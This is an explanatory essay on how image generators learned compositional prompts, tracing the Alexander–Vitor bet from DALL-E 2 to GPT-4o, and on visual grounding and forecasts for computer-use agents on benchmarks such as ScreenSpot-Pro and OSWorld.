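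Suppose the model represents a caption as the sum of its word vectors, which discards word order. Researchers call this a bag of words. If the batch holds a red sphere on a blue cube, a dog on a beach and a wedding cake, the model can still match every picture to its caption, because the captions use different words. It has trouble only if the batch also contains a blue sphere on a red cube. The two captions then get identical scores, so the model can give each a probability of at most 50%, and the loss for that picture is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If this happens to one picture in 10,000, ignoring word order adds about 0.00007 to the average loss. Training therefore does very little to teach the model which colour belongs to which object.

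The pictures looked like the work of such a model. Surge AI, a company that pays people to label and rate data, asked DALL-E 2 for a scene with a purple lake, a black pig flying overhead and a red cat sitting on a blue dog. None of the results contained a blue dog, and only one of the cats was red.

Google's Imagen, announced in May 2022, encoded prompts with a language model trained on ordinary writing, where word order matters more. It did better but still made binding errors. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus describes a test in which a Berkeley laboratory asked it for a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. Imagen drew the red cone and the green cube, but left out the grey cube and replaced the blue cylinder with a blue cube.

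Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and prominent critic of current AI methods, also reports that Imagen failed when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. A Google researcher then found a wording that worked. Since Imagen could draw the scene, Marcus concluded that the problem was in how it connected language to images. He expected the problem to persist because these systems treated a phrase as a string of words and had no separate step for working out its grammar. This inference was weaker, since a large network can learn to represent grammar without such a step.

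### What the two sides argued

Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and expected them to go away after a few months of research. Vitor thought DALL-E's failures showed that it lacked an internal model of the world, and that such systems did well only when the request was vague. He called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level general intelligence.

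Alexander's evidence came from language models. Marcus had published lists of simple questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, and Alexander, in *My Bet*, put the same questions to a newer version of GPT-3. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model answered between five and seven correctly, depending on how strict the marking is. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he scored it at four and a half. He extrapolated that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, much larger but otherwise basically the same, that would solve all the problems he had found in generated pictures.

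This test was flawed because Alexander asked only questions that an older model had got wrong, so he could find improvements but not new mistakes. These models' answers also vary between attempts. If a model gets every question right half the time at random, about half of its failures will look fixed when it is asked again, even though nothing has changed. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, credits the objection to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who went through the full set of questions and found a much smaller difference.

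Marcus offered a bet of his own, that he and Davis could find lots of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, turned it down because he expected them to succeed. He was claiming only that the next update would fix specific flaws in DALL-E. He and Marcus agreed on much of what would happen in the short run, but disagreed about whether a series of fixed errors was evidence that the same methods would eventually fix the rest. Alexander gave his own theory of how that would work close to 50-50 odds.

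### The terms of the bet

On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator that either of them could get access to, and they would ask it for five pictures:

- In stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
- In oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat that wears a top hat.
- As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
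- As a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick.
- As pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands.

The model would make ten images for each prompt and pass a prompt if at least one image was correct in every detail. Alexander would win if the model passed three of the five prompts. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Alexander gives the stake as $100 in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, while Surge AI wrote in 2022 that he stood to win $3,000. Alexander's figure is more credible because he was one of the two parties and asked Vitor for $100 at the end.

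Only one of the prompts names a colour. The others mostly test whether the model attaches an accessory to an unusual owner. In one, a fox should be wearing lipstick. Lipstick is much more common on people, and DALL-E 2 sometimes put it on the astronaut.

The rule favored Alexander's side. If a model draws a prompt correctly with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of its ten images will be correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. For p = 1/15, that is about 50%. If all five prompts were equally hard, a model that got only one image in fifteen right would give Alexander about an even chance of winning the bet. Vitor noticed soon after agreeing to the terms that counting only the best image made the task too easy, but he didn't try to withdraw.

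Whether the rule is reasonable depends on the use. An illustrator who can generate ten pictures and throw away nine may be happy with such a model, but a shop that automatically publishes the first picture of every product would not be. Davis made a similar point to Marcus in 2022, that rewording a prompt until it works is acceptable when a person supervises the system but does not make the system reliable.

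### From 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Parti | 2 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
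| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Alexander first claimed victory after three months. A reader who worked at Google had run the prompts through Imagen and another Google model, Parti. Imagen would not generate people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Alexander accepted Imagen's cat, llama and basketball pictures, and counted a robot in a small hat as a farmer. He added that Imagen had probably been this good before the bet began.

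Vitor did not concede, and other readers objected too. Edwin Chen of Surge AI then had ten of the company's raters judge the images. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five over the llama, because some didn't think the globe on its rear was a bell. None of them thought any robot looked like a farmer or any fox wore lipstick.

Surge AI had also shown raters pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. This is a stricter test than asking whether a picture fits its description, since people who have read the description know what to look for. In the guesses it published, no one who saw the fox mentioned lipstick, and no one said the llama's bell was on its tail. In a side-by-side comparison, twenty raters even preferred the older DALL-E 2 on the fox and farmer prompts. Alexander withdrew his claim.

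Chen reports in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that Surge AI repeated the exercise sixteen months later with five raters. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images. It got the farmer right in only two of ten, mainly because most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other three prompts, although two of the fox pictures came close.

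That makes 11 correct images out of 50, or 22%. If every image had had the same chance of being correct, each prompt would have had a 92% chance of at least one success, and DALL-E 3 would probably have won the bet easily. But the model, which Alexander had named in 2022 as the one that would solve everything, failed mostly on a few unusual combinations, such as a bell on a tail or a key in a beak, and more attempts would have helped little.

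By the end of 2024, Google's Imagen 3 may have been good enough to win the bet. The forum post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four passes, with no more than four images per prompt.

In the post, it failed only on the raven. Alexander counted three successes, because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Either count would have won the bet, but Chen did not answer his request for a ruling, so he let the time run out. Even by his count, success had taken two and a half years, far longer than the few months he first expected.

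On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly, each on the first attempt. Gwern accepted the basketball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms to allow robots, claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that he had behaved badly and apologised.

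GPT-4o succeeded because its language model generates the picture itself and can refer back to each word of the caption as it does so, whereas DALL-E 2 drew from a compressed summary of it. Alexander was right that better language processing would help a great deal, but wrong that the next DALL-E would only need to be bigger.

### A 90% forecast that failed

In December 2022, Metaculus opened the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), with Chen as the judge. The community forecast from 85 forecasters was 90%, with a range of 86% to 91%, but the question resolved No.

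The Brier score of that forecast, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, is 0.9² = 0.81. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Alexander reports that prediction market users had put the chance at 62%, which scores 0.38.

Alexander attached no probability to the original bet, but at even stakes it made sense only if he thought he was more likely than not to win. Because he won, any probability above 50% scores below 0.25. Someone who gave a 90% chance both to a win in 2023 and to a win by June 2025 would have scored 0.81 and 0.01, for an average of 0.41. Answering 50% to both questions would have scored better, at 0.25, even though this person was right that image generators would soon learn to do the task and was wrong about the timing by only about a year.

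One miss doesn't show that the Metaculus forecasters were overconfident in general, since a well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% ten times should expect to be wrong once. DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short and had two near misses on the fox, so a more lenient judge could have changed the forecasters' score from 0.81 to 0.01. Metaculus gives no date for the 90% figure. If it was the forecast at closing, people could already try DALL-E 3, and they probably misjudged how strictly Chen would mark more than how fast the technology would improve.

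According to Alexander's *Who Predicted 2023?*, the same question appeared in his own forecasting contest for 2023, which had about 3,300 entrants. Entrants gave whole-number percentages from 1 to 99 on 50 questions, and those in one part of the contest could spend at most five minutes researching each question (*ACX 2023 prediction contest*, 2024). With 50 questions, answering 90% on this one instead of 50% worsened an entrant's average Brier score by only 0.011.

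### Do five pictures show that the problem is solved?

Marcus objected both times Alexander claimed to have won the bet. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) argued that five prompts were far too few, that ten attempts at each made the test too easy, and that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the best one. He compared the result to flipping five heads in a row, which happens by luck one time in 32.

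Coin flips are an imperfect comparison because a generator that ignored the instructions would hardly ever put a key in a raven's beak, so even one correct picture is some evidence of skill. But the small sample makes it hard to judge how well a model will do on other prompts. A model that passes 55% of all prompts of a certain kind has a 5% chance of passing five out of five, so GPT-4o's perfect score is compatible with a fairly high failure rate on similar prompts. Vitor replied to Marcus that he meant the bet to make intuitions precise enough to be proved wrong, and had never meant it to settle the question scientifically.

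In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this showed image models had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies might have trained their models on them. He also found new failures within minutes. He asked GPT-4o for a row of five characters, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Three more attempts produced similar errors, and GPT-4o misread its own picture when asked to find the mistakes.

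Alexander answered that GPT-4o also succeeds on new prompts of about the same difficulty, so training on the old ones can't explain the result. Marcus's own testing supports Alexander. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene with a scientist holding a blue frisbee that has a red basketball resting on it, which directly tests whether the model gives each object the right colour.

Alexander had already reported that GPT-4o failed on a harder prompt. It could not quite draw a fox with lipstick, a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compares this to a person trying to remember all of a long description after hearing it once, though he admits that the model can access the prompt throughout. He expects the problem to disappear once models can draw one part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue.

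Prompt length explains some of the disagreement. Suppose a model gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would draw a scene with four details correctly 81% of the time, but one with twenty details only 36% of the time. Such a model would win most bets about short prompts, and a critic could still make it fail by writing longer ones. Length can't fully explain Marcus's examples, though, because they include a three-headed bear, and almost every bear pictured in the training data has one head.

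Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in large language models. In June 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 40% chance that he would still be able to get egregious errors out of language models in 2028, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. The market's question isn't restricted to pictures.

One of his 2022 examples has since become a joke. In April, Willison (2026) posted a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The astronaut has strangely long, gripping toes, but every rider is on the right mount. One picture that someone chose to share can't show how often the model fails.

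### Matching captions to pictures

A model that can draw a scene correctly may still fail to recognise one, as GPT-4o's misreading of its own picture suggests. Tests of recognition usually ask a model to match pictures with captions. The best known is Winoground, which Tristan Thrush, Candace Ross, Douwe Kiela and others released in 2022. Marcus describes it as a set of 1,600 items in which a model has to match two pictures with two captions. The captions contain exactly the same words in a different order. In one pair, the first caption describes some plants surrounding a lightbulb and the second describes a lightbulb surrounding some plants.

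This design removes the shortcut that contrastive training allows. A bag-of-words model computes the same vector for both captions, so it can't tell them apart. Winoground reported that none of the models it tested did much better than chance, while people scored about 90%.

The chance score on Winoground depends on the scoring method. If the model only chooses between the two possible pairings of captions and pictures, guessing succeeds half the time. Under a stricter method, the model scores each caption against each picture separately, and both correct combinations must score higher than both incorrect ones. There are six ways to choose which two of the four scores are highest, so a model that assigns scores at random passes one time in six. A forecaster comparing results from different years should first check that they used the same method.

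Those first results are now mainly of historical interest. Many early models compared one summary of the picture with one summary of the caption. A current vision-language model processes words and image patches together, so it can connect "red" with the patches that show the sphere. This removes the main cause of the early failures, though a model can still make binding errors for other reasons.

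Marcus's 2025 article also cited poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that involve working out the rules that transform coloured grids, with some puzzles combining several rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3, and later models have scored far higher. Models can receive the grids as rows of numbers, so these scores are better evidence about combining rules than about seeing which object is red.

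### Colour, position, number and absence

Colour was the first part of a description that image models drew reliably. By mid-2025, GPT-4o could usually give each of two ordinary objects the colour specified in a short prompt. Objects with a strong default colour, like the orange basketballs, took longer. GPT-4o could also draw simple relations such as holding, riding and being on top of something, even when the roles were unusual. It was less reliable with left and right, and users still caught it swapping them.

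These easier parts were close to being commoditised by then, but the bet alone isn't enough evidence that they had reached that point. Commoditisation requires at least three suppliers, and only Google and OpenAI had models that reached three out of five. Stable Diffusion, the open-weight model in Alexander's 2022 comparison, had passed none of the prompts.

Number and absence were harder. All the errors Marcus lists from his first picture of the five characters involve the number of arms, heads or wheels. "No wheels" is especially hard for a model that learned from captions, because people rarely mention what a photograph doesn't contain, and the word "wheels" nearly always accompanies a picture that has some. A generator that reliably paints a bicycle frame red may still add wheels when a shop asks for a frame without them.

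## Grounding: pointing at what a sentence names, and the 2025 forecast for computer use

A program that operates a computer has to output the position of whatever it clicks, and a click forty pixels too low may buy the wrong train ticket. An image generator can draw a red cup on a blue plate without reporting where the cup is. In late 2024, several hundred people forecast how well AI would handle a set of ordinary computer tasks a year later. Their median forecast was too low, though not by a wide margin, and it is hard to tell how much of the error concerned vision.

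### How a model returns a location

A language model produces text, so the simplest way for it to point is to write numbers. In an example from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, an agent opens a web browser by writing click(x=130, y=540). The numbers are distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the screen. A model usually locates an object in a photograph by writing four numbers, which set the edges of a box around the object.

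Some models write these numbers in ordinary digits, while others divide the picture into a grid and use a special token for each position. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, report that digits may work better, though nobody had compared the two in depth. This is possibly because a language model has already learned the order of numbers from text, whereas new tokens start without any meaning.

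Digits are still an awkward way to teach a model about location. If the correct coordinate is 200, an answer of 199 is one pixel off but has every digit wrong, while 900 is 700 pixels off but has only one digit wrong. Training that rewards the right next token can therefore penalize the closer answer more. Some developers now add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its answer lands in the right location, so 199 gets the same reward as 200.

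A box describes some objects only roughly. A box around a bicycle, for example, also contains much of the wall behind it. To cut the bicycle out of the picture, software needs a mask, a record of which pixels belong to the object. The vision-language model commonly passes a point, a box or an internal signal to a separate segmentation model, which traces the outline.

The segmentation model can also run first. It divides the picture into regions and prints a number on each, and the vision-language model answers with a region's number, such as "14". This method, called set-of-marks, lets a vision-language model point even if it is bad at writing coordinates. But it has to read the labels correctly, and it can't choose a button that the segmentation model missed.

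### Why small targets are harder

The usual score for a box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover together. An answer normally passes if this score is at least 0.5.

If a predicted box is the right size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right of a square object 100 pixels wide, the predicted and true boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000. The overlap is 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67, so the answer passes. With the same error on a square icon 24 pixels wide, the boxes share 4 × 24 = 96 pixels and together cover 576 + 576 − 96 = 1,056, so the overlap is 0.09 and the answer clearly fails.

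A sideways error of d pixels on a box w pixels wide gives an overlap of (w − d)/(w + d), which stays above 0.5 as long as d is less than a third of w. The rule for clicks is more forgiving, since any point inside the correct box counts.

| Width of target | Overlap after a 20-pixel error | Largest error that passes on overlap | Largest error at which a click still lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 0.67 | 33 pixels | 50 pixels |
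| 24 pixels | 0.09 | 8 pixels | 12 pixels |

A prediction that is off by 10 pixels on the small icon would fail under the overlap rule but count as a correct click. Scores under the two rules are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and pictures.

### From photographs to professional software

RefCOCO and its several variants are the classic tests of grounding in photographs. The model receives a phrase such as "book with three teddy bears on the cover" and has to return a box that overlaps enough with the correct one. Leading models already scored above 90% on the original version by 2023, so it is little use for comparing today's models. The format is also easy in one respect, because every phrase describes exactly one object, which is always in the photograph.

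Screens turned out to be much harder. For *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) asked people with at least five years' experience of programs such as AutoCAD and Photoshop to take screenshots during normal work, draw a box around one control in each and write an instruction for it. This produced 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-screen screenshot. A model's answer is correct if its point, or the centre of its box, falls inside the expert's box.

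The average target covers 0.07% of the screen, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot, an older test built from cropped screenshots. On a 4K monitor, which is 3,840 pixels wide, 0.07% is a square about 76 pixels wide. An early model such as QwenVL shrank every picture to 448 pixels across, which leaves a target about 9 pixels wide, narrower than the 14-pixel patches that many image encoders use.

The best model at release, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%, and GPT-4o scored 0.8%. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of controls with a text label but only 4.0% of icons without one. Li and colleagues think one reason is that professional icons have specialised meanings that rarely appear in the web data most models are trained on.

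Much of the trouble was resolution. When the software cropped the area around OS-Atlas-7B's first guess and the model was run again on the enlarged crop, the score rose to 40.2% with no further training. With crops of 512 pixels instead of 1,024, the score was only 25.1%, because too little of the surroundings remained.

This fails when the first guess is in the wrong part of the screen. Asked to delete a file, the model picked a file tab in a code editor in the background and then searched around it. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o suggest where to search, based on how programs are laid out (a "new" button is often near a "delete" button). The score rose to 48.1%, more than twice the paper's headline figure of 18.9%, although GPT-4o could hardly point at anything itself. Anyone forecasting from the headline figure should have taken this improvement into account.

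| Reported | System | Score on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B, with GPT-4o guiding the search | 48.1% |
| October 2025 | GUI-Spotlight, 7 billion parameters | 52.8% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 76.9% |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5, no tools | 87.3% |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 92.7% |
| October 2026 | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, with zooming | 80.1% |
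| October 2026 | GPT-5.5, with cropping | 87.9% |

The October 2025 score comes from *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), the three scores without tools from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the last two from a comparison of published results in *MHVF* (2026). Scores rose from 18.9% to 92.7% in less than two years, a gain of 4.0 in log-odds. Some of the gain came from bigger models and some from encoders that accept larger images, so a forecaster can't assume the next two years will bring as much.

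### Is grounding commoditised?

Grounding on ordinary screens is nearly solved. On ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot, the open-weight Qwen3-VL reaches 94.3% with a method called SPARK, according to *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026). *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 95.6% for its own model. *GlassGround* (2026) identifies eight specialised open models with strong scores on screenshots, which come from several developers and have between 8 and 35 billion parameters.

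Open models are behind at pointing to the small controls of professional software. KV-Ground-8B, the best of the 8-billion-parameter models compared in *MHVF*, scores 80.9% with an added search method. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was offering in mid-2026, scores lower without tools, but GPT-6 Astra scores 12 points higher.

That gap matters more when a task takes several clicks. Suppose a task needs ten clicks on targets this difficult, each click succeeds independently, and the program never corrects a mistake. A model that hits 92.7% of targets would finish the task 47% of the time, and one that hits 80.9% would finish it 12% of the time. Real agents get a new screenshot after each click and can often recover from a mistake, so both figures are too low.

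Small models have improved too. Liquid AI's 2-billion-parameter LFM3-VL-2B scores 55.5%, according to the company's own figures, which LLM Reference's *ScreenSpot-Pro* collects. A model of that size can run on a laptop, and it finds almost three times as many targets as the best model did at the start of 2025. People who want to automate clicks on ordinary web pages can now choose among free models, though an engineering firm automating its design software still has a good reason to pay for a model.

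### What forecasters expected of computer use in 2025

OSWorld is a set of 369 tasks on a real computer system, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. The agent gets an instruction, sees the state of the computer and acts. When it stops, a script checks whether the files and settings are correct. *OSWorld*, the project page of XLANG Lab, which built the benchmark, reports that the best model at release in April 2024 completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%.

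The people tested were computer science students who knew basic software but had not seen these tasks or programs before. They typically took about two minutes per task. Their score of 72.4% is therefore that of a capable newcomer, and an experienced office worker would probably do better.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that included a question about the best OSWorld score by the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Of the 421 respondents, 352 answered the OSWorld question.

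The question covered more than vision, since an agent could work from screenshots, from the accessibility tree (a text listing of the controls on the screen, made for screen readers), from both, or from a screenshot with marks. The 12.24% at release came from GPT-4 using the text listing alone. The 24.5% that respondents saw as the starting point came from an agent that used marks, while the best agent working only from screenshots scored 22.0%.

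The median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. In log-odds, the starting score was −1.13, the forecast 0.41 and the result 0.97, so forecasters expected a gain of about 1.5 and the actual gain was 2.1. The table compares this with the survey's other percentage benchmarks, using Epoch AI's scores for each.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain in log-odds | Actual gain |
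|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The forecast for OSWorld, the only one of the four benchmarks that involves looking at pictures, ranked in the middle for accuracy. The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3, the model behind the jump to 24%, while the survey was open, and Epoch AI notes that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

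Respondents could also give 80% credible intervals, and 127 gave valid ones for OSWorld. Of these, 85.8% contained the result, which suggests that respondents were slightly underconfident. But Epoch AI first recorded the result as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. Its appendix on the intervals still lists the old figure, and fewer intervals may contain the new one. The revision also raised the error of the median forecast from about 6 points to about 13.

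A much smaller group forecast more accurately. In early 2025, ten forecasters on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the same score at 70.8%. By June, eleven forecasters put it at 72.3%, with the middle half of their distribution between 62.9% and 82.3%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024). A group this small can be right by chance, and those who forecast in June had seen several months of progress that the survey's respondents had not.

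On 24 January 2025, four days after the survey closed, XLANG Lab announced that OpenAI's Operator agent had scored 38.1%. That increase was, in log-odds, two-fifths of the gain the median respondent expected for the whole year. By June, the best agent was at 42.5%, according to *OSWorld-Human* (2025).

In October an agent called Agent S3, running on GPT-5, came close to the human score by making ten attempts and choosing among them. *Checking in on AI-2027* finds that the agent passed, some weeks late, the August projection in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. It is debatable whether ten attempts should count. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, which copied the survey's question, allowed any system that worked within realistic constraints and had no unfair advantage over people.

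### The reasons behind the forecasts

Some respondents explained their forecasts. According to Epoch AI, those with high forecasts tended to see OSWorld as a set of engineering problems that enough work would solve, while those with low forecasts tended to argue that the tasks needed multimodal skills, which language models were bad at.

The second argument was reasonable in 2024. GPT-4o could barely find a small button, and *OSWorld* (2024) examined 550 failed attempts by agents using GPT-4V, OpenAI's earlier model with vision, and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. But the argument also depended on two assumptions that turned out to be wrong: that grounding would improve slowly and that agents could not avoid it. Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro rose quickly during 2025, and Epoch AI points out that an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. For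 example, it can add page numbers to a document by writing a few lines of code that edit the file.

Some critics think OSWorld's tasks are too easy to support large claims. Epoch AI describes them as simple and gives duplicating a slide as an example. A program that can do most two-minute tasks may still be unable to do work that takes a person an afternoon.

OSWorld also changed during the forecast period. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, notes that a major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, that a tenth of the instructions had changed again since then, and that another tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web. Repairing faulty tasks can raise scores even if the agent hasn't improved. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible because of faults, an agent that scored 60% would score about 67% once they were fixed. The human score of 72.4% dates from before the update,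 so "human level" on OSWorld is only approximate.

### How much of the jump came from better clicking?

The finding about mouse clicks sets a rough upper limit on the gain from better grounding. If the agent that scored 24.5% failed for the same reasons as the GPT-4V agents, and accurate clicks would have fixed every failure that involved a bad click, better grounding would have raised its score to 24.5 + 0.75 × 75.5, or about 81%. That is more than enough to explain the 72.6% result.

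That assumption is too generous, because a failed attempt can contain both a bad click and a bad plan. If accurate clicking had fixed only half of these attempts, the score would have been about 53%, and the other 20 points would have had to come from something else.

Later studies suggest that clicking errors came to account for a smaller share of failures. *WeaveBench* (2026) tested leading models on long tasks that mix the graphical interface with typed commands, and attributed only about 4% of failures to visual grounding. Agents more often stopped too early, lost track of the task or produced something that only looked like the required result. They also tended to use typed commands even when they had a mouse tool.

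*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorted the failures of one small model, GPT-5.4-mini, on three benchmarks. The most common failure was "hidden operation blindness" on OSWorld and bad grounding on WebForge, a set of web tasks. *OS-Omni* (2026) reports that agents working only from screenshots still select a neighbouring button or the wrong cell, especially in dense office files.

The share of failures that involve bad clicks is also a poor measure of improvement in grounding, because it can fall even if the agent clicks no more accurately. Suppose an agent fails 80 of 100 tasks, with bad clicks in 60 of those failures, and a later agent fails 20, with a bad click in one. The share falls from 75% to 5%. But the later agent might make as many bad clicks as before and recover from them, and researchers who record only the final cause of each failure would still report 5%. A cleaner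 test would run OSWorld with an old grounding model and then a new one, keeping the planning model the same.

Most likely, bad clicks were the main obstacle in 2024, better grounding removed most of that obstacle for everyday programs during 2025, and better planning and the use of code account for the rest of the improvement. Any exact split would be a guess. Planning was still wasteful in mid-2025, when *OSWorld-Human* found that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. One agent's score fell from 42.5% to 17.4% under the paper's strictest measure, which also counts efficiency.

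### Computer use in 2026

Scores on the revised benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, soon passed the human figure. *State of AI · 2026* (2026), a list of records on the news site gentic.news, listed H Company's Holo3 at 80.4% in April, and the site later listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4%. Open-weight models were close behind some paid ones. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* shows 75% for GPT-5.4 in May and 73.1% for the open-weight Kimi K2.6, but only 52.3% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. That small model is good at finding controls, so its much lower score is another sign that computer use takes more than grounding.

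In June 2026 XLANG Lab released a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, and scripts check an average of 27 points per task, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Results can be reported as full completion, which counts a task only if the agent passes every check, or as a partial score, which is the average share of checks passed.

The partial score and the full-completion rate can differ widely. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each of 27 checks would have a partial score of 90% but would fully complete about 6% of the tasks. In early results, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol led Steel.dev's leaderboard, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), in July with a partial score of 62.6%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus had a partial score of 21.5% and fully completed 2.8% of the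 tasks.

OpenAI later reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that work without internet access, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its speed. The score that settled the 2025 forecast happened to be 72.6% too, but it measured something quite different, because it counted finished tasks and those tasks were far shorter.

There are few forecasts for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to a new survey on benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion, which closed on 25 January 2026 and can't be fully scored until the year is over. Manifold had a play-money question about OSWorld-Verified. Its background text described the benchmark as "far from saturated" when the best system scored roughly 61%, about 84% of the human score. Within months the leading model scored above 80%.

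Full completion on OSWorld 2.0 is a better question for a 2027 forecast than another score on OSWorld-Verified, which has too little room left above 83%. It is also closer to what an employer would pay for, since someone who has to find and fix the one wrong figure in a finished spreadsheet may save little time.

### Where pointing still fails

Crowded pictures remain difficult. *GroundAnything* compares models on Dense200, a set of densely packed scenes, and VisDrone, a set of drone pictures with many tiny cars and people. The score combines the share of real objects a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. LocateAnything, a recent model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, scores 80.1 on Dense200 and 61.0 on VisDrone when it generates coordinates one token at a time.

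In its fast mode, which produces many coordinates at once, LocateAnything scores 65.6 and 56.4. A hundred boxes require 400 coordinates, so a user who wants to locate every car in a car park must either wait longer or miss some. The wait would barely matter for a RefCOCO phrase, which needs only one box.

References that require reasoning are a separate problem. A model can find "the blue button" by its appearance, but it needs knowledge of the program to find "the control that undoes the last change to this layer." SPARK scores 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro but 44.7% on UI-Vision, another test with desktop software. A forecaster who treated ScreenSpot-Pro as a measure of all screen grounding would overestimate SPARK's UI-Vision score by 31 points.

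*GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested seven representative models on spatial instructions using real screenshots from UI-Vision, and none of them hit a single target. Counting near misses raised their accuracy only to between 6% and 23%, so the models were mostly choosing the wrong element rather than clicking slightly beside the right one. Zero for all seven is suspicious, because another method scores 44.7% on UI-Vision. The items may be unusually hard, or the test may compare coordinates incorrectly. If the result is sound, sharper images alone won't fix these errors.

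A model can also click precisely on the wrong item in an online shop. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested agents that had to find an item on a website from a description or from first-person video, such as a mug the user had just held. In the ordinary computer-use setting, 90.2% of failures came from not matching the reference to the right item. Overlap scores would capture little of this, because an agent may locate every mug on the page correctly and still choose the wrong one.

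Older tests don't check whether a model can recognize that an object is absent. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit note that standard tasks assume each phrase describes exactly one object, and that earlier models struggled when a phrase referred to several. Newer versions include phrases that match several objects or none. RefCOCO doesn't penalize a model for always returning a box, but an agent that always picks a target will press something else when told to press "Export" on a page that has no such button.

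In video, a model must also find when something happens. If the right answer is the stretch from 10 to 20 seconds and the model answers 12 to 22, the two stretches share 8 of the 12 seconds they cover together, an overlap of 0.67. The model may also have to draw a box around the object in every frame, and the object can leave the picture, return, or pass behind something that looks the same.

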